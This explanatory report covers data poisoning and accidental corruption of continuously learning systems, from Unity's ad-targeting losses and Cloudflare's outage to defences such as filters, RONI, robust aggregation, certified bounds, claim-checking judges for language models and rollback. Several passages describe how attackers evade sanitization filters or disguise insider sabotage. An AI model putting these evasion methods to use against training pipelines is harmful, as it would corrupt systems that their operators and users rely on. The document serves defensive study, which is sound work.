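Unity, which makes software for building video games, also sells advertising in games. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to find new players for a game at a price that gives the developer a target return. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), chief executive John Riccitiello told investors that two problems had hurt this business. A fault in the platform had made Audience Pinpointer less accurate, and Unity had lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer.

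The public account of the platform fault is vague. On the call with analysts, one asked Ingrid Lestiyo, who ran the business, whether it was a software bug or a data problem. According to Unity's transcript, she answered that a combination of things had reduced the accuracy. She was clearer that the customer's data had not caused the whole loss and were one example among several incidents that had damaged the training data. In August she described the problems with data quality and with the tool's accuracy as "separate yet interrelated".

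Unity estimated that the two problems would cost it about $110 million in 2022, counting their direct effect, the slow recovery, and the delay to new features while engineers worked on repairs. It expected roughly 60% of the cost in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth, or about $66 million, $33 million and $11 million. The estimate includes nothing for February and March, when revenue had already slowed, so the full loss may have been higher. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $110 million the bad data caused. Calling this "a $110 million poisoning incident" would be wrong, both because Unity describes an accident and because the figure includes other losses.

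The losses built up gradually. January was strong, February was slightly affected, and March was worse. According to Unity, falling revenue was one of the early signs. Advertisers in this industry watch their returns closely, and they spent less as the tool's results got worse. Lestiyo's engineers then used customers' data and Unity's own data to trace the causes. Unity therefore noticed the damage late, at about the same time as its advertisers. They didn't leave Unity altogether, but a tool that finds players at the wrong price is no use to a developer whose business depends on tenths of a percentage point.

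Recovery took time because Unity had to rebuild the data, retrain the models, and then wait for advertisers to see better results and return. Riccitiello said the past 90 to 180 days of data provide most of their value, so the problem would partly correct itself as new data came in. But this reliance on recent data also limits how fast anyone can repair such a system. Suppose a model trains on the last 90 days of data, and the most recent 30 contain bad records. If the operator keeps those records, they stay in the training set for up to another 90 days. If it deletes that month, the model has a third less data and is missing the most recent and valuable part. Either way, the model won't have a full 90 days of good data until three months after the last bad day.

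On Unity's 9 August earnings call, Lestiyo told investors that the data problem was over, and that the company had kept the bad data away from all its models and improved its monitoring and incident response (*Q2 FY2022 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2022). Unity had eight task teams working seven-day weeks on this and related engineering work (Unity, 2022). The tool's accuracy was recovering, but second-quarter revenue from the division that includes advertising was $159 million, 13% lower than a year earlier. Unity also cut its forecast for the year a second time, from $1.35–1.425 billion to $1.3–1.35 billion, blaming the economy and the difficulty of predicting when advertising revenue would turn around.

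Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies have strong commercial reasons to keep AI services available, because they lose money and customers when there are outages. Unity's experience suggests that these incentives may prompt companies to act only after the damage is done. Riccitiello admitted that the company had "built more for growth and less for resiliency". Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with interruptions such as a disabled data centre, which are hard to miss, but the people responsible for preventing outages may not recognise a model's gradual decline as one.

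### Models that diverge without bad data

A continuously learning system can break down even when all its data are correct. In *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*, Tang, Drori and colleagues (2023) describe how this happened to models that rank videos on YouTube. The training loss suddenly shoots up, which is called loss divergence, and the model may become unusable. The researchers report that larger and more complicated ranking models are more prone to loss divergence, which wastes a great deal of computing and delays the development of new models.

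They conjecture that a step size that was safe becomes too large when the model reaches a region where the loss curves sharply. A model with a single parameter shows why. Let x be the distance between the parameter and its best value, and let the loss be ½ × c × x², where c measures the curvature. The gradient is c × x, so one update gives

new distance = (1 − step size × c) × old distance

At a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 50, each update halves the parameter's distance from its best value. If the curvature rises to 300, each update moves the parameter to the other side of its best value and twice as far away. After ten such updates, it is 1,024 times as far away as when it started, and the loss is about a million times as large. Divergence starts when the step size times the curvature exceeds 2.

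An ordinary training run can reduce the step size over time to stay stable, but a recommender that has to keep up with new videos and changing tastes can't reduce it very far without becoming slow to learn. YouTube's models also predict several things about each viewer using shared parameters, so a large error in one prediction can disturb the others. Capping the size of the gradient, which Pang and colleagues' attack got past, did not reliably prevent divergence at YouTube either. Tang and colleagues developed a method called Clippy that limits the change in the parameters instead, and found that it made training much more stable without slowing it down.

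A loss can shoot up on a normal batch, though an operator might well suspect that someone has poisoned it. Deleting the batch would not help if the model's parameters are already in a region where the next normal batch would have the same effect.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

On 18 November 2025, an error in a data file took down much of the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The case is relevant because the file supplied data to a machine learning model and came from inside the company, although no model learned anything wrong. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

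Cloudflare uses the model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. Every five minutes, a database query creates a file that lists the features, or request properties, that the model uses. Cloudflare sends each new file to every machine in its network because attackers change their methods quickly.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions to make access safer and easier to control. The query didn't specify a database, so it now also returned rows from tables that had been hidden from it, and the file more than doubled in size. The program that routes traffic had reserved memory for 200 features, though the file normally held about 60, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and most traffic wasn't flowing normally again until 14:30.

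Sites on an older version of the software didn't crash, but the model gave every request a score of 0, which marks it as a bot. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors. The same file made some sites unavailable by causing an outage and others by rejecting legitimate requests.

The crash at least made the problem obvious. If a similar error made the spam filter in the first section count every word twice, the filter would keep running but learn from everything about twice as fast as its designers intended. For an invoice that again started with a probability of 0.20, one false report at a step size of 0.1 would raise 20 weights instead of ten, and the probability would rise to 0.55 instead of 0.36.

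Recovery was also easier than it would be after bad training. Cloudflare stopped producing new files, replaced them with a known good one and restarted the program. A learning system that had trained on the bad file would also have needed its old parameters restored. One of Cloudflare's follow-up measures is to check the files it generates as strictly as user input. This seems sensible for training data too, since most of the people in the table above supply data that an operator would normally trust.

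### Telling malice from error

Cloudflare's engineers first thought they were under attack. The errors came and went, which is unusual for an internal fault, and the company had been worrying about a recent series of huge attacks that flood a network with traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' computers, also went down at the same time by coincidence.

An investigator should start from how often incidents turn out to be attacks and how often they turn out to be honest mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one incident in 20 is malicious and the evidence is ten times as likely after an attack as after an error. The odds of an attack rise from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%, so even quite suspicious evidence can leave an honest mistake as the more likely explanation. A team that has just suffered an attack may overestimate the share of incidents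 that are malicious.

The timing of the failure is often the most useful evidence. Cloudflare's errors began 23 minutes after the change to the database. They came and went because the query, which ran every five minutes, returned a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database. An outside attacker would have had no particular reason to follow that schedule. Investigators can compare the start of the damage with the record of code releases, new guidelines and changes to permissions. This works less well against an insider, who can time an attack to match somebody else's release.

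What the bad records have in common can also help distinguish an attack from a mistake. Records with an accidental fault tend to share a technical origin, such as one version of an app, one server or one customer. They include harmless errors as well as harmful ones, because nobody chose them for their effect. An attacker wants records that do a lot of harm and still get through the filter. Against the request-length detector, the most effective attacker always sends the longest request that the detector accepts. The lengths therefore rise steadily with the limit, from 600 characters to 699 over 100 requests, which is hard to explain as a bug. A broken program that sends 590 characters every time also moves the centre, but only from 500 to 557 after 100 requests, and it can never move the centre past 590.

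An attacker could send 590 characters every time to look like a broken program, but would then do much less damage. Insiders can disguise an attack without giving up as much damage. An engineer who wants to ruin a model can enter a step size of 1 and call it a typing error, and the record of that one act will look the same as a real mistake. Investigators then have to rely on the circumstances, such as whether the engineer normally worked on that setting, went around a review, switched off an alarm beforehand or deleted a log afterwards. Whether it happens again matters even more. Microsoft's team could be confident that somebody had planted the doctored printer file partly because they later found thousands of others like it.

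The amount of damage is weak evidence of intent. In one of the experiments by Abbasi and colleagues, random noise did more harm than a deliberate attack. Proof of an attack also does not identify the attacker, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend access controls and logs that nobody can alter. If an agent and an engineer share an account, even a perfect log may not show which of them acted.

### Recovering before the answer is known

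An investigation can take weeks, and the model may keep learning throughout. At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, a two-week investigation would span about 67 checkpoints. The damage may keep growing even if nobody adds more bad data.

The immediate steps are the same whether the cause is a hostile engineer or a wrong setting. The operator should stop training, return to a checkpoint from before the damage and keep the suspect data out of the next batch. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the operator has lost a few days of learning. Cloudflare worked in this order. By 13:37 its engineers were confident that the feature file was the trigger, and their quickest repair was to restore an older version of it. That would have fixed the service whether an attacker or a colleague had produced the bad file.

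Someone should copy the logs, the bad records and the damaged checkpoints before cleanup starts, because cleanup can destroy evidence that an investigator needs. If an insider is a suspect, someone outside the team that runs the model should keep the copies.

Whether the cause was an accident or an attack affects how far back the operator should go and when the model should start learning again. After an accident, the damage usually dates from one change, and the operator can resume learning once it has reversed that change. An attacker may have tried several times before anybody noticed, so the last checkpoint that performed well could already contain poison. Until the operator knows the cause, it is safer to serve an older version without further updates, for as long as that version remains accurate enough to use. A mail filter might remain usable for several weeks. For Unity, where recent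 data provide most of the value, an old model would also have lost money, though probably less than one still learning from bad records.

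## Preventing, detecting and undoing the damage

An operator can stop training and restore an old checkpoint no matter who caused the damage, but by then people have already used the damaged model. Defences earlier in the learning loop limit which records reach training, how much each record can change the model, and which updated models go into service. They all also make the model slower to learn real changes.

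### Limits on who can teach the system

In the first section's example, a thousand fake accounts sent half of a mail service's spam reports. The operator could limit all accounts less than a month old to a combined 5% of each batch. A cap on reports per account would not have helped, because each account sent only one. If new and established accounts sent 1,000 reports each, the 5% limit would make a report from a new account count about a nineteenth as much as one from an established account. For the request-length detector, cutting an attacker's share from 50% to 5% reduces the maximum shift of the centre from r to about 0.05r. But the limit also takes away most of honest newcomers' influence, and an attacker can wait a month or buy older accounts.

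The cap also has to be measured in whatever changes the model, which for SpamBayes is words rather than messages. An overall cap does little against a planted claim about an obscure subject, because few other people rate answers about it. The operator could ignore ratings on a subject until ten unrelated accounts have rated answers about it, but the model would then learn nothing from users about most rare subjects.

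Caps don't limit staff, who can change every record at once. The operator can require a second person to approve changes to rewards, filters and step sizes, and make the training program reject values outside a set range. For example, if someone typed a step size of 1 instead of 0.1, the run would stop before it ruined the model.

*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that organisations record where their data came from, restrict access to them, and use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering. The US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued this non-binding guidance jointly. A hash can show that someone altered a record after the system logged it, but it can't show that the record was false from the start, for example because a user deliberately reported a legitimate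 email as spam.

### Filters for unusual records

An outlier filter drops records that look very different from the rest. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) tested a filter that missed 2% of the poisoned records and wrongly dropped 2% of the clean ones. If 1% of 10,000 records are poisoned, such a filter removes 98 of the 100 poisoned records and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about two thirds of the records it removes are clean. These clean records are probably not a random sample, because the first records of a real change also look unusual. If they were random, losing 2% of the clean data would hardly matter.

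The attacks in that test were not designed to get past the filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to evade filters and tested them against five, including one that drops records far from the average of their class and one that drops records with no close neighbours. Every existing attack they tried failed against these filters. With their own attacks, adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% even with the filters in place. They put the poisoned records in a few tight clusters, so that each had close neighbours, and placed the clusters where the other filters would accept them. Their attacker knew the training data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most spammers would know.

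*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) works out when filters protect a linear classifier that updates on every record. The analysis assumes an attacker who knows the filter and the whole stream, can add records anywhere in it, and wants to steer the final model to a chosen target.

Suppose a spam classifier uses one feature, on which legitimate messages average +5 and spam averages −5. The correct rule is that positive scores indicate legitimate messages. A record labelled legitimate strengthens this rule if its score is positive and weakens it if its score is negative. A training-data filter that accepts legitimate-labelled records within 3 of their average accepts scores from 2 to 8, all of which strengthen the rule. If the filter treats spam the same way, the attacker can't reverse the rule, however many records they send. With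 a limit of 6, the filter accepts scores from −1 to 11. Records between −1 and 0 weaken the rule, and although each has little effect, the attacker can send many of them.

When records have more features, the filter's shape matters as well as its width. Wang and colleagues found that a cap on the overall size of a record never prevents rapid poisoning, because small records can still push in any direction. The attacker needs only a fixed number of extra records to get ten times closer to the target. If someone other than the attacker assigns the labels, poisoning can be easy or impossible, depending on which inputs the attacker can find. A "slab" filter, which measures a record's position only along the line between the two class averages, gave the best protection. In experiments it could stop the attacks while accepting 70% to 80% of clean records.

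They also tested a more realistic attacker, who supplies 10% of the stream at fixed points, doesn't know what comes next, and aims to cause errors throughout. In an easy artificial task with one feature, the attacker could cause errors on at most 10% of the clean records. In a hard one with 10,000 features, where each clean record has information about only one of them, the attacker could almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean records. On four real data sets, error was usually lowest when the filter accepted 70% or 90% of clean records. Stricter filters slowed learning, and looser ones let the poison work faster.

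These results assume that the operator builds the filter from clean data that the attacker can't alter. If the filter keeps learning from the records it accepts, an attacker can gradually shift what it accepts, as with the request-length detector. If it never changes, it will eventually reject legitimate records as normal data changes.

### Testing the effect of each record

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) drops a record if training on it makes the model worse. Nelson and colleagues proposed it along with their attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. To judge a message, the operator draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from mail it already has. It trains one filter on the 20 and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares their mistakes on the 50. It does this for five different draws and averages the results.

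Each dictionary message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, out of about 25 in the test set. Ordinary spam messages each caused at most 4.4 more errors. A threshold between these two values caught every attack message and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Nelson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. RONI missed the attacks aimed at one expected email, because such a message does not visibly worsen the filter's results on the test set.

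RONI works against dictionary attacks because a single email can do a lot of harm, but *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) points out that it doesn't suit cases where each record has a small effect. In tests on models that predict numbers, RONI sometimes did worse than no defence at all, and in one comparison it raised the squared error by 18%. The paper's own method, TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the records it fits best, did consistently well. But Koh and colleagues showed that attackers can design poisoned records that fit the damaged model closely, which might get past a defence like TRIM.

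An attacker who knows about RONI can also send more records that each do less harm. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found that RONI missed most attack records with a small effect and that a good threshold is hard to choose by hand. RONI also requires a lot of computation. With five draws, testing each record takes ten training runs, or five if the operator reuses the runs without the new record. This is practical for a program that counts words, but not for a large neural network. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) calls RONI sample-inefficient, and *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes a similar problem with the computation needed for outlier removal in general.

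RONI may also keep a filter from adapting to real changes in mail, because its test messages are old. If a bank starts to use phrases that only spammers used last year, a filter that learns the bank's messages are legitimate will let through some of last year's spam. RONI would measure more mistakes and might drop the bank's mail from training.

### Weakening each update

As with the request-length detector, a smaller step size slows a persistent attacker without lowering the limit they can reach, and it slows adaptation to real change just as much. After a real change, a running average takes 7 updates to move halfway to the new value at a step size of 0.1, 69 updates at 0.01 and 693 at 0.001.

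The operator can also change how it combines the records in a batch. Suppose 95 of 100 records give a gradient of −1 for some parameter, and five poisoned ones give +50. The plain average is +1.55, so the parameter moves the wrong way. The table compares averaging with three other rules, both for this batch and for an innocent case in which 30 users have changed their minds about what counts as spam.

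| Rule for combining 100 gradients | 5 poisoned at +50, 95 honest at −1 | 30 honest at +1, 70 honest at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +1.55 | −0.40 |
| Average after capping each gradient at 2 | −0.85 | −0.40 |
| Average without the ten highest and ten lowest | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Median | −1.00 | −1.00 |

All three alternatives keep the parameter moving the right way under attack. The median does this by ignoring any minority, so up to 49 of the 100 users could change their minds without affecting the model. Capping each gradient gives the same result as the plain average in the innocent case, so it is the better choice when real change starts with a few users. However, the operator has to compute a separate gradient for every record, which takes more computing or memory. Capping only the gradient of the whole batch, as in the experiments by Pang and colleagues, needs fewer resources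 but would shorten a step in the wrong direction without correcting it.

Operators sometimes add a penalty that discourages large parameters, which limits how much any one record can change the model. But Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make poisoning easier. With a weaker penalty, a model can fit a few odd records without changing how it treats the rest, whereas a stronger one forces it to trade off accuracy on the odd records against accuracy on the others.

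Penalties on moving away from the previous model have limits too. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied learners that train on one task after another. They proved that if an attacker shifts the data in a fixed fraction of the tasks, in some cases no choice of penalty can guarantee that the model eventually learns the right answer. The poisoned tasks look statistically the same as real changes, so a penalty strong enough to resist them would also stop the model from learning real changes.

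### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. Certified robustness is a proof that no attacker within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of damage. Earlier certificates covered attackers who alter a stored data set once. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) extended certification to attackers who observe the model after every update and adjust their attack.

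They assume that each record comes from the attacker with a fixed probability and must lie within a permitted region. The proof uses a score for every state the model can be in. The aim is to find a number c such that, from every state and for every permitted record,

expected score after the update − score now + loss now ≤ c

The loss can exceed c in one step only if the score is expected to fall. Since the score can't fall forever, the average loss over a long run is at most c.

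The request-length detector is a simple example. Let the loss be d, the distance the centre has moved, and let the score be d / [step size × (1 − v)], where v is the attacker's share. On average, one update changes d by at most step size × [v × r − (1 − v) × d], so it changes the score by at most r × v/(1 − v) − d. The average change in score plus the loss is therefore at most r × v/(1 − v), whatever the value of d. This is the limit from the earlier section, and on average it holds for any attack strategy, as long as the detector still accepts ordinary requests.

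Bose and colleagues calculated such bounds for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, including image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. None of the three attacks they tried exceeded the bound. They also used the bounds to choose step sizes and penalties, and found that poor choices left a model much more vulnerable. They have not extended the calculations to deep networks. Because the bounds limit only the long-run average, a model could still perform very badly for a short time. The bounds also assume a fixed probability of poisoning, so they don't cover an attacker who saves all the poison for one burst.

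### Learning only from supported claims

When a language model learns facts from its users, the operator can check whether a claim is true before training on it. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested this in October 2026 on three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models learned from a stream of claims, and in most tests 30% of the claims were lies. Some lies were about real facts that the model already knew, and others were about invented people.

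Some recent methods train a model on whatever text is most surprising to it. Models trained this way learned 99% to 100% of the lies about known facts, because a lie that contradicts what a model has already learned is always surprising to it. The researchers then added a judge, another language model that had to approve each claim. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and a trusted source for half of the invented people, the model accepted 6.4% of the lies as true, the same as before this training. It also learned only 51% of the true new facts, compared with 86% with a perfect judge, because Gemini rejected almost every true claim that had no source.

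The models could also hold back any claim that strongly contradicted what they had already learned. This stopped many lies but also most real news, such as a change in a known fact. To recover the news, the researchers let a held-back claim through if a trusted source confirmed it. The table gives results for a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time, with sources for half of the claims.

| System | Real updates learned | New facts learned | Lies per 1,000 claims used in training |
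|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90% | 81% | 44 |
| Judge, and hold back contradictions | 24% | 60% | 32 |
| The same, but accept those a source confirms | 62% | 72% | 24 |

Real judges were stricter than the simulated one. Two other language models accepted only 30% and 40% of real updates, even when they had a trusted source confirming the update. The system also depends on sources that the attacker can't forge. When the researchers planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, the number of lies rose to 65 per 1,000, compared with 41 with the judge alone in the same runs.

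Each of these lies concerns a single fact, so the experiments are weak evidence about attacks that make a model useless. But they show how many true updates a careful gate can reject. A public office's assistant that ignored most rule changes would gradually become unreliable even without an attacker.

### Release gates

Every model that passes these defences still needs a test before it serves users. *Online AutoML* (2026) cites a survey that found that systems at the edge of a network that learn from live streams are particularly vulnerable because they have no offline checks. The test needs labelled cases from outside the training stream, because if the labels come from the same users who train the model, false reports corrupt the test as well.

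The number of cases depends on how small a fall the operator wants to notice. Suppose each version answers its own random set of cases. The operator accepts a 5% risk of stopping a model that is no worse and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall from accuracy p₁ to p₂. The usual approximation is

cases per version ≈ 6.18 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 6.18 comes from the two chosen risks. For a fall from 90% to 88%, this gives 6.18 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,000 cases. For a fall from 90% to 89.8%, it gives about 280,000. At a minute per label, the smaller test takes 50 hours of work and the larger one about 4,700 hours.

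A slow decline can therefore pass a gate that compares each version only with the one before it. Suppose accuracy falls by 0.2 points with every update and the gate tests each version on 3,000 cases. The table shows the chance that the gate raises an alarm at a given update.

| Updates so far | True accuracy | Alarm when comparing with the previous version | Alarm when comparing with the original version |
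|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.8% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 89.0% | 8% | 35% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 8% | 80% |
| 15 | 87.0% | 8% | 98% |

A healthy model sets off the alarm 5% of the time, so an alarm rate of 8% gives almost no warning. At one release every five hours, false alarms would come about every four days, and an operator who reran the test after each alarm would soon let the declining model through. Comparing the model with a fixed reference catches the decline after about two days.

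Running both versions on the same cases makes the test more sensitive, because only the cases where exactly one version is right affect the comparison. If these make up 2% of the total, detecting a fall of 0.2 percentage points takes about 31,000 cases instead of 280,000. The operator should keep the reference version fixed but refresh the cases, since an updated model may do worse on last year's cases because it has learned this year's rules.

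If the operator lists the categories that matter, a small test can catch narrow failures that an average hides, such as a filter that junks all mail from one bank. With 500 categories and five cases in each, 2,500 cases would be enough to spot any category where the model fails completely. If three or more errors in a category counted as a failure, a model that is right 98% of the time would trigger a false alarm in only about 4% of test runs.

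This kind of gate can't filter out lies about single facts. Metales and Grabenheinrich undid any update that lowered the model's score on a test of unrelated knowledge. With a judge that was right 70% of the time, this undid about 38 updates per run. The share of lies among the learned claims hardly changed (14.7% with the test and 15.3% without it), but the model learned only 40% of the new facts instead of 67%. A lie about one subject barely affects answers on others, so the test discarded true claims along with false ones.

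Accuracy also may not reveal that an attacker has prepared a model for a sudden collapse, so Hu and Duan monitor the model's parameters. After each task, their method compares the last two changes to the model, with the influence of earlier tasks removed, and raises an alarm if the result is far above its recent average. It can't tell which of the two tasks was bad, so it discards both. In two image tests, they poisoned 10 of 100 tasks at random. The method caught every attack but also discarded up to ten clean tasks. In one of the tests, accuracy alone gave no clear sign of the attacks. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes a similar defence, which saves a checkpoint before each task and skips the task if the parameters change faster than they did on a known clean one.

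### Undoing the damage

Once a bad model is in service, the operator has to find a checkpoint from before the damage. The search may be quick if the damage stays visible once it has appeared. The operator can then test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, which takes at most seven tests for 67 checkpoints. This method fails if the poison lies dormant, as in the models that Sanderson and colleagues trained. Storage is rarely an obstacle. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 90 days of checkpoints, saved every five hours, need about 7 terabytes.

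If an operator restores an earlier model but leaves the bad data in the training set, the damage usually returns. Suppose a mail filter trains every night on the last seven days of reports, 1,500 a day, and an attacker sends 300 false ones a day on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. On Thursday the operator restores Sunday's model. That night's training data still contain 900 false reports out of 10,500, as many as the night before, so the filter learns the same errors again. This continues until the last false reports leave the seven-day window the following Wednesday.

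The logs aren't the only thing to clean.

| What the operator leaves in place | What happens when training resumes |
|---|---|
| Bad records in the logs | The model trains on them again |
| Stored old examples used for replay | Each new batch contains some of the poison |
| The running total of past gradients (momentum) | Updates continue in the old direction for a while |
| The penalty's record of which parameters are important | The penalty may protect the wrong parameters |
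| The outlier filter's idea of normal | It keeps accepting the attacker's records and rejecting honest ones |
| The attacker's accounts, or the bug | New bad records arrive |

Momentum is easy to forget because it isn't part of the model that users see. Many training programs move the parameters by this running total, which keeps, for example, 90% of its previous value at each update. At that setting, the momentum left over from a long, steady attack would push the restored model as far as nine more poisoned updates. Metales and Grabenheinrich restore this training state along with the parameters, and Hu and Duan restore the settings of their penalty.

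After the cleanup, the operator can train the restored model on the good records it missed, test it against the fixed reference and let it learn again. Recovery is harder in federated learning because the server has no logs to clean. *PDLRecover* (2025) describes earlier methods in which the server stores past models and every participant's updates, then estimates what the model would have become without the attackers. The stored updates can reveal information about the participants, which weakens the privacy federated learning is supposed to provide.

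In the meantime, the operator can keep the service running with a frozen fallback, an older model that has been tested at length and is no longer trained. It should be recent enough to be useful but old enough to predate a slow attack, so keeping two, perhaps one a month old and one a year old, is safer than keeping one. An old model would serve a mail filter better than a business like Unity's, which depends on recent data. Regular resets, such as those that kept RDumb from collapsing, are scheduled rollbacks and don't require anyone to notice the damage first.

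### Defences that cause an outage

A defence can make a system unusable without any attacker. Suppose the operator of the request-length detector fixes its centre at 500 characters to prevent drift. The website then adds a longer form, and ordinary requests grow to 650 characters. The detector flags them all, so nobody can use the site. A detector with a moving centre would also fail if the length jumped all at once, because it learns only from the requests it accepts.

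Nelson and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem. Their second defence reset the filter's thresholds to fit the scores of recent mail. Under a dictionary attack, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all spam as "unsure" even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mailbox, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

Defences that reject data also give attackers a new way to stop a model from learning. Hu and Duan warn that if attackers poison nearly every task, a rule that discards suspicious tasks would discard everything. Because Hu and Duan's rule throws out two tasks at a time, poisoning every second task might be enough. The model would then learn nothing new, though its operator might believe it was still learning.

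Using several defences together rejects more honest data than using any one of them. If three filters each accept 90% of honest records and make independent mistakes, only 73% get through all three, and the rejected ones are probably mostly new kinds of record. An operator can check how much honest data is being lost by having someone review a random sample of rejected records each week. If the share of honest records in the sample jumps, most likely either the data has really changed and a filter is blocking the change, or a filter is faulty.

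Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to deal with these risks. If such a system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, and it mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust. It sets no accuracy threshold or limit on how fast a system may learn.

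These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Spam filters, shopping recommenders and coding assistants would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not cover most of the systems described here, and their operators would decide how to protect them.
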